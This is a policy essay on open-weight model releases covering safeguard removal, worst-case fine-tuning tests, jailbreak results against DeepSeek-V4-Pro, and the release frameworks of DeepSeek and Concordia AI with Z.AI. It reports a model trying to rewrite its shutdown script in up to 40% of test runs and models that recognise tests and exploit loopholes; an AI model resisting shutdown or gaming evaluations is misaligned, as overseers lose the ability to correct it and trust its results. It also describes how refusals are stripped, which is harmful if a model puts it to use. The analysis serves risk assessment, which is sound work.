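A site like Hugging Face is one of the few parties that can affect thousands of derivatives at once. In *Responsibility follows control*, Buytaert proposes making such sites responsible for showing where a model came from and checking that its files are intact. Hugging Face already provides fields for a model's licence, parent and training data, but people can publish a model without filling them in.

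Hosting sites also differ in which models they keep. Civitai still offered Stable Diffusion 1.5 after Runway had deleted it from Hugging Face. A publisher that relies on hosting sites to take down harmful versions would need agreements with several of them, and each site would have to recognise the model even if someone had renamed it.

Platforms could probably do more about missing information. Xu and colleagues simulated what would happen if Hugging Face applied new rules to models with no clear licence. One rule gave each of these models the strictest terms among its ancestors. It did not change the seven-step horizon when the site enforced it on fewer than half of those models, mainly because many families have no ancestor with clear terms. Another rule required every model to have a declared licence. At 75% enforcement, it moved the horizon to about 20 steps on average, though individual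 runs ranged from 8 to more than 30.

The second result looks better partly because the simulation's rule labelled a model restrictive by default when it had no terms to inherit. An outsider could then read a clear answer on the model's page, but that answer might not reflect anything the model's maker intended.

According to Tse and colleagues, TC260, China's national standards body for cybersecurity, recommends that open-source developers and communities work together on rules that cover risk disclosure, prohibited uses and who has which security obligations. A publisher could treat such an agreement with a hosting site as part of its allocation of responsibilities under A.10.2. The site would have consented to it, which is not true of an allocation written only in the publisher's internal documents.

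### When a modifier becomes a provider under EU law

The European Union's AI Act can impose duties on someone who modifies a model, whether or not that person has agreed to a standard. The Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model to document it, among other things. Under the main test in guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a modifier also counts as a provider if the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original model. For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁴ operations, that threshold is 2 × 10²⁴ operations.

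Developers don't always publish how much compute they used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find or estimate that figure, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models, and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. Someone who exceeds the threshold with a model without systemic risk has to document only the modification.

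This test could cover a company that retrains a base model heavily for its own product, but it will almost never cover someone who only removes safeguards. The House committees say removing them costs "a few thousand dollars in compute" for the newest model from Zhipu (Z.AI), the Chinese company that helped write Tse and colleagues' framework. According to the committees' figures in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), lowering the model's refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6% cost an estimated $4,400.

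Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training the much older Llama 2 models cost $6 million. A third of that is $2 million, more than 400 times the cost of stripping Zhipu's model. Cost is only a rough stand-in for the number of operations, but a more exact comparison would hardly bring the two close together. The Commission's rule measures how much work someone has put into a modification, which is a reasonable way to decide who should write documentation but a poor way to find the modifications that make a model more dangerous.

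ISO/IEC 42001 has no such threshold. A certified company that fine-tunes a model is responsible for its own derivative even if the training took one afternoon. But the standard applies only to organisations that choose to adopt it, and someone who uses a made-up name to publish models with their safeguards removed is unlikely to seek certification.

### Where responsibility has someone to follow

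Buytaert's principle works well for companies like Airbnb. Airbnb decides what its assistant can see and whether a person reviews its work, and Alibaba can't make those decisions for it. Airbnb also has the staff to test the model and a reputation to protect. If Airbnb were certified, clause 8.1 and the controls on suppliers and intended use would give an auditor specific things to check. Anysphere controlled what it told customers about Composer 2 and was better placed than Moonshot to inform them, so it makes sense to hold Anysphere responsible for what it said.

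The principle is less helpful when the person in control can't do what responsibility would require. A hobbyist who merges two models on a home computer controls the upload, but probably doesn't know how to test whether the result can help someone make a pathogen. A publisher might assign that testing to "downstream modifiers" under A.10.2, and the assignment would look complete in the publisher's documents even though nobody would do the test. Some uploaders also lose interest or abandon their accounts, and their models stay online with nobody to answer questions about them.

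Buytaert is right that a person who strips a model's safeguards and uses it for fraud deserves the blame. But blame comes only after the harm, and only if the police can find the culprit. No licence, hosting site or product builder can control a private copy on that person's machine beforehand.

Buytaert recognizes this difficulty for the gravest dangers. If a model made catastrophic harm much easier, he writes, its release could be the last moment when anyone had meaningful control over it. His principle then makes the developer responsible before it publishes. A developer shouldn't score that part of the risk lower because it has assigned duties to people downstream. It has to assume that some people who download the weights will ignore every condition attached to them, and work out what those people could do with the model.

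## How well the risk of a release can be measured beforehand

To work out what other people could do with a model, a developer has to test the modified versions they might make after its release. It can measure how often the version it plans to publish refuses dangerous requests, but people who intend harm have the least reason to use that version.

A worst-case assessment estimates how dangerous the model could become if a capable attacker modified its weights. A marginal-risk assessment then compares the model with what people can already get. By January 2025 there was broad agreement on the marginal approach, according to the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025). A developer needs both assessments, because the worst case alone doesn't show whether withholding the model would protect anyone, and comparing models with their safeguards intact shows little about what attackers could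 do with them.

### What refusals hide

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, defines the safety gap as the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. It measures this gap in two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models range from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights.

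A model's score for "effective dangerous capabilities" is the product of two measurements. The first is the share of correct answers on a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are harmless in themselves but test knowledge that a weapon-maker or hacker would need. The second is the share of 1,111 openly dangerous requests, written for the study, that the model answered.

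Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology requests, while versions with the safeguards removed complied with up to 95%. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it.

A simple calculation shows why the gap grows with size. Suppose both models answer 4% of dangerous requests as shipped and 90% once stripped. The small model's score rises from 0.02 to 0.50, and the large model's from 0.03 to 0.77. The two look almost equally safe as shipped because refusals hide the difference in knowledge, so a developer that tested only the shipped versions could conclude that its larger model was no more dangerous than the smaller one.

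The score is a rough measure of dangerous capability. Random guessing on a four-option multiple-choice test scores about 25%, and a model that answers harmless questions correctly may still fail at a real dangerous task. Dombrowski and colleagues also studied only two model families, neither of which had safeguards designed to resist tampering. But their main finding doesn't depend on the exact score, since the models kept their knowledge and refused far less often after their safeguards were removed.

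An attacker may not even need to change the weights. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026), also from FAR.AI, reports tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then a recent Chinese open-weight model. The model refused every direct request for help with cyberattacks, terrorism, or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but three kinds of manipulative prompt got past its refusals in 98% to 100% of attempts in every area. The attacks took between 15 minutes and two and a half hours to prepare, and the model stayed almost as capable in biology, chemistry and coding as before.

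Struppek and colleagues ran these tests through DeepSeek's own API, so the hosted service had the same weakness. One of the three attacks had already circulated on social media for use against an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked unchanged on the new one. DeepSeek could therefore have found that weakness before release by trying the same attack.

DeepSeek later commissioned an outside test of an updated version. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that Concordia designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results, that DeepSeek had no chance to revise or veto them, and that the fee didn't depend on the outcome. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that in one test, the model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40% of runs without the provider's filters and in 12% with them.

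The filters blocked 70% of the attempts. A company that downloads the model should expect something closer to the 40% figure unless it builds its own filters. Similarly, Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), discussing businesses that prefer to host their own models, reports that the new version was safer than the previous one but its protections were still fragile.

The framework that Concordia wrote with Z.AI doesn't cover loss of control, meaning AI systems that escape human direction. Tse and colleagues left it out because they saw no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse, and they promised to add it if such evidence appeared. A staged test can't show how often a model would resist shutdown in ordinary use, but the difference of 28 percentage points between the filtered and unfiltered versions is a reason to reconsider that decision.

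### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI has published the most detailed worst-case assessment of an open-weight model. Before it released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the assumed attacker as a team with strong technical skills, its own specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. Such a team couldn't train a model like gpt-oss from scratch, but it could train the published model much further.

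The researchers first produced a version of the model that refused almost nothing. They then trained one copy to do as well as possible on biology tasks with the help of a web browser, and another to solve competition-style hacking puzzles. They used OpenAI's own best training methods because they reasoned that few attackers would have anything better.

The researchers compared gpt-oss's results with those of OpenAI's o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had judged below its "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. For the biology comparison, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what an attacker might get by tricking the public version. They also compared gpt-oss with the strongest open-weight models of the time, from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

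| Test | Result for the specially trained gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| Four internal biology tests | One point above o3 on practical laboratory knowledge, below o3 on the other three |
| Four biology tests run with the non-profit SecureBio | About level with o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1-0528 with web browsing |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Slightly above the original gpt-oss but within the margin of error, and below o3 |
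| Five simulated computer networks | No successes without hints, for gpt-oss or o3 |

The extra training helped much more in biology than in hacking. Part of the gain in biology came from removing refusals, since the original model scored zero on one test because it declined to answer. The original model had never refused the hacking puzzles, so removing refusals could not improve its scores on them. It mostly failed them for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach. In biology, the specially trained model was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had built training data for that skill.

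An attacker can also try again after failing. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. Someone using their own computer to search public code for weaknesses might be able to make that many attempts, but an intruder in a live network would risk discovery with each one.

According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded from these results that gpt-oss did not reach High in either area, even after the extra training. The researchers themselves concluded that the release might add a little to the biological capability of open models without substantially advancing it.

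The comparison with other open models probably makes gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was. The researchers gave it extra training and tools that they didn't give the others, so any lead it had came partly from this. But their estimate of its maximum capability may be too low, because their hacking data contained no previously unknown flaws in real software, their tools were basic, and an attacker could train the model on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

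Small differences in the scores mean little in either direction. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts gpt-oss 1.2 points below OpenAI's best closed model on the test of practical laboratory knowledge, while Wallace and colleagues put the specially trained version one point above o3. The two figures may refer to different versions of gpt-oss, and the margins of error on some of OpenAI's tests were several points wide. The ranking is less worrying than the 2026 paper's finding that the best models on that test, open and closed, came within five points of the estimated score for human experts.

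### Whether a safeguard will last

A worst-case assessment would show lower risk if safeguards survived further training. Several research groups have tried to build such safeguards, but their early tests often overestimated the safeguards' strength.

In August 2024, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* introduced TAR, a training method it described as the first to withstand the demanding attacks in its own evaluation. That December, Qi and colleagues published a re-examination of TAR and a similar method, which, according to Dombrowski and colleagues' summary, found that small changes in an attack's settings could remove safeguards that their designers had presented as resistant. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues add in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that TAR made models write less fluently and damaged unrelated abilities.

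An attack can fail because the safeguard is strong or because the tester chose poor settings, and the result looks the same in both cases. A safeguard's inventors also have less reason than an attacker to keep searching for settings that defeat it. Tse and colleagues conclude from this research that evaluations can lead reviewers to overestimate how durable a safeguard is, and that estimates of residual risk should have a wider range for open weights than for hosted models.

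In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested safeguards built to stop people from fine-tuning a model for harm. The safeguards' designers had concentrated on attackers who train the model further. Simpler, well-known attacks that involve no training raised the success rate from under 10% to between 16% and 96% across three standard sets of harmful requests. A developer that had tested only fine-tuning attacks would have reported a rate under 10% in good faith and underestimated the risk.

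Removing dangerous material from the data before training has worked better. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They trained some on an ordinary collection of text. For others, they first removed documents related to dangerous biology, about 8% of the main collection in the stricter version. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing as the training.

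The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics and did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tests. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) on related biology. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps, so the improvement was more than tenfold. A filtered model has to learn the subject, which a model trained only to refuse already knows.

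The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool. Adding a second kind of safeguard helped, but no combination the researchers tested withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied documents containing that information. The models were also small, and the researchers trained them only until the unfiltered version answered half of the biology questions correctly. The results don't show whether filtering works as well in models a hundred times larger, which may be able to work out missing facts.

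OpenAI's experience suggests that partial filtering does little. When training gpt-oss, it cut the amount of text from several biology collections roughly in half and filtered out some hazardous material. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a hosted model trained on the full amount. This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because a model can learn a fact from half as many documents but can't learn it from none. A developer should therefore measure what its filtered model knows, rather than lower the model's risk score merely because it used a filter.

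### What to compare a release with

Marginal risk depends on what the developer chooses to compare the model with. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek's new policy uses both the strongest open model at the time and the leading closed models available through an API. The two comparisons can give different answers, because an open model well ahead of other open models may still be behind everything OpenAI and Anthropic sell.

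Comparing an open-weight release with closed models tends to make it look safer than it is, because a host can later restrict or withdraw a closed model. Other open models are a more stable baseline because they can't be withdrawn either, but if a developer uses only those, the comparison becomes more permissive with every release.

Several groups have estimated how far open models trail closed ones. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two leading Chinese open models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a general index. Lyptus Research looked only at cyberattacks, in a study reported by The Decoder.

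| Estimate | What it covers | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, most of 2025 | Cyber abilities | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber abilities of GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | 291 cyber tasks | About 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |

For models released in 2026, a lag of four to seven months is a better estimate than the older figure of six to twelve months. Many papers, including the 2026 one by Casper and colleagues, still give the older figure, which is based on studies from 2024 and 2025.

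Because open models lag behind closed ones, a developer of open models can use a dangerous ability in a closed model to guess when its own might have it, and can prepare the right tests. In July 2025, for example, OpenAI chose to treat its hosted ChatGPT Agent as High in biology and chemistry. With a lag of six to twelve months, open models of similar general ability would appear between January and July 2026. That doesn't prove that any of them reached High in biology, because general ability and biological skill can develop at different speeds, but a developer publishing a leading model after that should have expected to be asked whether its model had.

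Each estimate describes a past gap between open and closed models, and AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict how far behind future open models will be. Part of its evidence came from 70 narrow tasks, with five attempts at each and a limit on how much text the model could process. On these tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier.

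The number of tokens a model can use during a test greatly affects the result. Lyptus measured a model's ability by how long the tasks it could complete would take a person. When the researchers raised the token limit for the closed model GPT-5.3 Codex from two million to ten million, without changing its weights, the figure rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder. A developer that tests its model with a low token limit can therefore miss most of what a patient attacker could do with it.

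Budgets also make it harder to compare open and closed models. The Decoder, reporting on the AISI study, notes that the open models cost much less to run. If testers allow both kinds the same amount of text, they ignore the extra attempts an attacker could buy with the money saved. If testers allowed both the same amount of money instead, the gap might be smaller than four months, or might not exist for some tasks.

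### Small increases that add up

Bengio and colleagues worry that a series of models, each slightly more dangerous than the last, could all pass a test of marginal risk. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI share this concern and therefore write that developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

Suppose experts agree that a model scoring 60 on a test of dangerous biology would give a novice real help, and that the best open model scores 45. Every developer follows the same rule, which allows a release if the model scores no more than 4 points above the best open model available. Four companies then publish models in turn, scoring 49, 53, 57 and 61. Each company has followed the rule, but the fourth model crosses the danger line, within perhaps a year. If the test has a margin of error of several points, as some of OpenAI's did, none of the companies could be sure that its model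 was more dangerous than the one before it.

An absolute limit at 60 would stop the fourth release. It would do much less good if a fifth company had already published a model that scored 62, since anyone who wanted the dangerous help could use that one. Supporters of the marginal approach are right about this case. But their argument applies only after someone has crossed the limit, so it doesn't justify the company at 57 in crossing it first. A developer can use both tests, relying on the marginal one for most releases and on the absolute one to stop those that would be the first past a serious threshold.

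Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether the overall trend in capability has changed the level at which they should stop releasing models. This takes more work than checking the latest rival model, because the developer has to keep old results and repeat old tests. Otherwise it can't tell how much more dangerous the best open model is than the best one two years ago.

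Cybersecurity shows how quickly an absolute level can change. In August 2025, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could get through any of OpenAI's simulated networks unaided. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* described a test in which GLM 5.3, an open model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The two tests measure different things, so their results can't be compared directly. Still, a developer that had compared GLM 5.3 only with the previous open model could have missed that such attacks had become this cheap.

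### How much testing a release deserves

Few developers could repeat OpenAI's tests, which assumed an attacker with millions of dollars to spend on computing and required specialists in biology and security to build. Requiring the same tests from everyone who publishes a small translation model would end most open releases and reveal almost nothing about how dangerous the models are.

Paskov and colleagues found that most open-weight model families had none of the four kinds of evaluation they looked for. Some developers may test more than they publish, but outsiders have no evidence of it. The researchers propose what they call proportional evaluation, because most existing evaluations, which developers designed for closed models, leave out the risks specific to open weights.

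*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) describes proportionality as weighing what a test would reveal against the burden of running it, and choosing a lighter test if the burden is far too great for what would be learned. It makes sense to begin with light tests, such as multiple-choice questions. If a model clearly fails at simplified versions of a dangerous task, it will probably fail at the real one, and the evaluator can stop. If it does well, a more demanding test is justified. Before any results exist, the evaluator can use early signs of risk, such as whether the developer plans to make the model openly available.

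A cheap test of an open-weight model has to include a version with its safeguards removed. Otherwise, failure will show only that the refusals worked. The software that Dombrowski and colleagues published can compare models of up to about 300 billion parameters with and without safeguards on a single machine with eight high-end chips, which a university group or a small company could afford to rent. Such a test won't show the most that a well-funded team could get the model to do, but it will show whether the model seems harmless only because it refuses to answer.

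Tse and colleagues propose basing the amount of testing on how a release compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them would need the most intensive evaluation, including an outside audit; one that matches them would need standard evaluation; and one well below them would need only simplified tests. This is a sensible starting point, but the best closed models keep improving, so a model that would have had the full audit in 2025 might get only simplified tests in 2027, even if the world's defences had not improved.

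They also want developers to repeat the relevant tests after any material change in the training data, training methods, design, tools or form of release. A company that hosts a model and later decides to publish it would need new tests even if the weights were identical. ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the developer to decide whether to test again.

### What a test result can support

If testers manage to make a model dangerous, that is firm evidence that it can be done. Simple prompts got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's refusals, for example, so an attacker could get past them too. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that a model is safe, because someone else may succeed. It is useful only if the testers were at least as capable as the attackers they had in mind.

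In OpenAI's August 2025 study, a team with some of the best training methods in the world and a large budget couldn't make gpt-oss clearly more dangerous than o3 in biology or hacking. Weaker attackers using similar methods at that time would probably have failed too. The study doesn't show what someone could do with the same weights in 2027, with better training methods, more capable tools or help from a newer model.

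Later improvements are hard to quantify. Lyptus found that letting one model work for longer was enough to more than triple the length of task it could handle. New attacks have repeatedly appeared against safeguards that their designers thought secure. Tse and colleagues also note that the newest models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. If a model behaves differently under test, even a careful evaluation can underestimate the risk, and the developer may not notice.

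A developer can be honest about this uncertainty by recording, along with the score, the date, the attacks it tried, the budget it assumed an attacker would have, the models it used for comparison and the range in which it thinks the true risk lies. If several months pass before the release, it can check whether new attacks have appeared and try those. Tse and colleagues ask developers to reflect the wider uncertainty in how they report and use an estimate, and a single figure in a risk register can't show that uncertainty.

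When the estimated risk is a range, the decision to release a model can depend on which end of the range the company uses. Suppose a company accepts risk scores up to 9, where the score is likelihood multiplied by severity. Its tests of a stripped model suggest a likelihood of 2 and a severity of 4, so the score is 8, within the limit. But the risk team thinks that attacks discovered in the next two years could raise the likelihood to 4 and the score to 16. The sales team will want to apply the limit to the lower score and the risk team to the higher one. ISO/IEC 42001 allows either rule, provided the company applies the same one to its other models.

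## Release approvals that developers have written for open weights, and their record

Before testing a model, a developer can decide which results would stop its release and who has the authority to stop it. Two detailed sets of rules for open weights appeared in China in late 2026. In November, Concordia AI and Z.AI published a framework for any developer to use, and on 3 December, DeepSeek issued a policy for its own models.

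Both draw on the general framework that Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory updated in July 2026. The framework defines red lines, which are outcomes nobody should accept, and yellow lines, which are early warnings that call for stronger precautions. The red lines cover cyberattacks, biological harm, chemical harm, mass manipulation and loss of control over AI systems.

### Why the same skill counts for more once weights are public

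Tse and colleagues judge a release on four dimensions. The deployment environment is where and how people run the model, including the laws that apply and any supervision. The threat source is whoever or whatever could set off the harm, such as a criminal, a careless user or a fault in the model itself. Enabling capability means the skills that make a particular harm possible, especially the bottleneck skills an attack depends on. Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover from it.

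A release crosses the threshold when it creates more danger than society can absorb. Environment, threat and capability together determine the danger, and resilience determines how much of it society can absorb.

Suppose a model can find flaws in the software that runs a town's water pumps and write programs that exploit them. If the developer publishes the weights, the environment changes because nobody has to supervise the copies. The threat grows because criminals and foreign intelligence services can use the model unobserved. Reviewers also have to consider greater capability, because a well-funded team could train the model to do more. The town's defences improve only in that the water company can now use the model to look for flaws in its own software. The same skill can therefore be within the limit when the model is available only through an API and exceed it once the weights are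 published.

To estimate the threat, Tse and colleagues sort potential attackers by their resources. Ordinary users copy published tricks for getting around refusals. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine, and professional teams can retrain the whole model and build agents around it. Well-resourced actors have data, money and computing power comparable to the developer's. The developer has to set its limit according to the strongest group, because that group can share its work with the others.

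Tse and colleagues say the higher limit for hosted models assumes that the company's internal governance works. A host that never reads its logs therefore does not qualify for it.

Resilience is the most original part of the framework and the hardest to apply. Tse and colleagues say that publishing a model can strengthen defences, but that it lowers the overall risk only if defenders adapt faster than capabilities improve and attackers gain access. They measure resilience in the society that receives the model, but a weight release reaches every country at once. Defences also vary within a country. A large city may fix its pumps in a week while a small town takes a year. The developer has to decide whose defences to assess. If it assesses those of its home country, it may publish a model that other countries can't cope with.

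Tse and colleagues recommend judging the four dimensions together instead of setting a pass mark for each. This is reasonable because the dimensions affect one another. For example, a modest skill can do great damage where defences are poor. But the framework has no unit for comparing danger with resilience, so two careful reviewers could reach different conclusions from the same evidence, and a reviewer under pressure to release could choose the conclusion that favours release.

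### Green, yellow and red zones

The judgement places a model in one of three zones, which determine what the developer may do.

| Zone | Risk that remains | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned copies | Publishes the weights with documentation and collects reports of harm |
| Yellow | Tolerable only if the developer and hosting platforms take further measures | Releases in stages, admits vetted researchers and auditors, limits access to approved uses, or hosts the model while it evaluates a weight release |
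| Red | Unacceptable, because the model crosses a red line | Suspends or postpones the release and evaluates again |

A model that refuses every request for help with a nerve agent still doesn't belong in the green zone if a fine-tuned copy would give dangerous help.

The yellow zone differs most from its counterpart for hosted models, which relies on identity checks and filters. Most yellow options for open-weight models keep the weights out of general circulation, at least for a time. Letting approved users download the weights is the least secure option, because a single leak would end the developer's control, although the developer would know who had received copies. Relying on hosting platforms is also risky unless they have agreed to help, as Runway's withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5 showed.

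A release in the yellow zone needs "authorization", but the framework doesn't specify who should give it. Tse and colleagues say that a developer still needs risk committees and review boards, and they mention proposals for a dedicated open-source committee. A company that adopted the framework would have to choose who authorizes these releases and decide whether they could overrule its chief executive.

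The framework is also unclear about loss of control. It leaves this risk out of its list of those that open weights make worse, but the red lines it adopts include it. A developer whose model resisted shutdown could read the framework as requiring them to suspend the release, or as setting no special requirement. The cautious reading is better because the red-zone rule is the clearer text.

### DeepSeek's separate decision on weights

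DeepSeek's policy is more specific about procedure. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026) describes the document as a public summary of an internal framework. The company hosts its models on its website and through an API, and also publishes weights. Under the policy, approval to host a model doesn't cover publishing its weights, which needs separate approval.

观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reported on 4 December that DeepSeek had already removed the document from its website, and described its contents from copies readers had saved. Removing the summary doesn't cancel the internal rules, and ChinaTechNews still described the policy as current after the removal. But outsiders can't easily hold DeepSeek to a text it no longer displays.

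DeepSeek's risk management policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains that a model that can deceive people poses a different risk if it has no tendency to do so. That distinction helps predict accidents, but it is less useful for predicting misuse of open weights because an attacker can train a harmless model to behave badly.

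Every candidate for a weight release also has to go through tests with the filters around DeepSeek's hosted service switched off, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

Switching off the filters leaves the refusals that the model learned in training, which a skilled attacker will also remove. To find the most that an attacker could get from the model's weights, DeepSeek would also have to fine-tune them, as Tse and colleagues recommend.

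### Three tiers and a committee

DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest models that anyone can download and with the leading closed models. It does this separately for each risk area because a model with an ordinary overall score could still be the best available at something dangerous.

| Tier | Ability in one risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | A routine assessment |
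| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, safeguards, tests without filters, consideration of a staged release, and committee approval |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and committee approval |

程 (2026) adds in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that at L2 DeepSeek must prioritise safeguards that still work after release. This requirement favours removing dangerous material from the training data over adding a filter that users can omit.

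In its red-line analysis, DeepSeek assesses how far the remaining risk is from an outcome it considers unacceptable. It considers the deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability, 观察者网 reports, but not societal resilience. DeepSeek therefore has no formal basis for relaxing its limit when hospitals improve their security, or for tightening it when hospitals are unprepared for a threat. Experts might still consider that lack of preparation when they judge how severe the harm would be.

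At L3, the policy requires a sufficient distance from the red line and requires DeepSeek to record it, but sets no number for "sufficient". ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and doesn't promise to publish the full analysis, so an outsider would learn that a margin exists but not how large it is.

Evaluators also record the severity and likelihood of each harm, the uncertainty and its source, and the model's marginal and cumulative contributions to the risk. The cumulative score doesn't determine the tier, however, so a model can have a worrying one and still be L1.

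DeepSeek won't release a model if it finds the remaining risk unacceptable. It can pause the release, choose another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). This rule also applies below the upper tiers, which matters because an L1 model gets no automatic red-line analysis.

The DeepSeek committee that approves L2 and L3 releases has at least seven members. They come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. Outside experts may join when necessary, but every member could be an employee. DeepSeek keeps the people who test models separate from those who manage releases, which protects the test results from commercial pressure, but the committee includes staff from the teams that build and sell the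 models.

For each release, DeepSeek promises a model card confirming that it assessed the model under the policy. 程 reports that the card will name the risk areas, summarise the results, including any outside tests, and give the reasons for releasing the model. This is one of the policy's best features. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require a developer to record its reasons for releasing a model or to make them public.

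The policy's treatment of licences is less convincing. 程 says the licence and acceptable-use terms are supposed to cover the harms the policy identifies. But DeepSeek releases most of its weights under the MIT licence, which, like Apache 2.0, doesn't restrict use. DeepSeek would need a different licence to bind people who download its models to such terms.

The policy also covers theft. A model that DeepSeek decides to keep on its own servers becomes open-weight if somebody steals the files and posts them, so withholding a model works only if the company can keep its files secure.

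### An invented model under both sets of rules

Suppose a company has trained a model and tested it in three risk areas, scoring each from 0 to 100. Neither document uses such a scale, and all the numbers here are made up. The red line is the score at which experts believe a public model would cause unacceptable harm. The yellow line is 15 points lower.

| Risk area | Strongest open model | Leading closed model | New model without filters | New model fine-tuned for harm | Red line |
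|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 70 | 85 | 66 | 78 | 75 |
| Chemical and biological harm | 40 | 60 | 45 | 52 | 65 |
| Manipulation | 25 | 30 | 31 | 33 | 80 |

DeepSeek's rules and the framework by Concordia AI and Z.AI rank the new model's three risk areas in opposite orders. Under DeepSeek's rules, the company compares the model's score without filters to the reference models' scores, and the model is L1 for cyberattacks, L2 for chemical and biological harm, and L3 for manipulation. Under the framework, the company compares the model's score after fine-tuning to the lines, and the model is in the red zone for cyberattacks, yellow for chemical and biological harm, and green for manipulation.

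The disagreement over manipulation does little harm. No model is good at manipulation yet, so the new one can have the highest score in the world with only 31. DeepSeek's rules would require a red-line analysis. Even the fine-tuned version would have a margin of 47 points, and the committee could approve the model quickly. Tse and colleagues would also want intensive testing of a model that exceeds the best closed ones, so the company might do much the same work under either set of rules.

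Cyberattacks are the serious case, because a fine-tuned copy would be three points over the red line and Tse and colleagues would therefore suspend the release. DeepSeek's tier depends only on whether 66 is less than 70, and nobody has to compare any score with 75. A careful evaluator could still object under the general rule against unacceptable risk, and a committee member might raise the problem while reviewing the biology result. If the model had been L1 in every area, it wouldn't have needed to go to the committee.

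DeepSeek could catch the problem by using the fine-tuned score. At 78, the model would be L2 for cyberattacks and over the line in the red-line analysis. But DeepSeek could fairly object to comparing its fine-tuned model with a competitor that had not been fine-tuned. If the strongest open model scores 81 after the same training, the new model is L1 again, and DeepSeek can argue that attackers already have a better model.

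Tse and colleagues accept part of that argument. They write that a model adds minimal risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and easy to get. But they would also suspend any model that crosses a red line, and they don't say which rule applies when the two conflict. In this example, a sensible reviewer would first ask whether criminals use the other model and whether it costs more to run. The cost matters because a free model that runs on a laptop could spread an attack skill that previously required a rack of expensive chips.

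### Limits that move when competitors do

Suppose a year later the strongest open model scores 88 for cyberattacks and the company's next model scores 86. The new model is L1 again, although it scores 20 points higher than its predecessor. The red line hasn't moved, but DeepSeek's tiers no longer prompt anyone to consult it.

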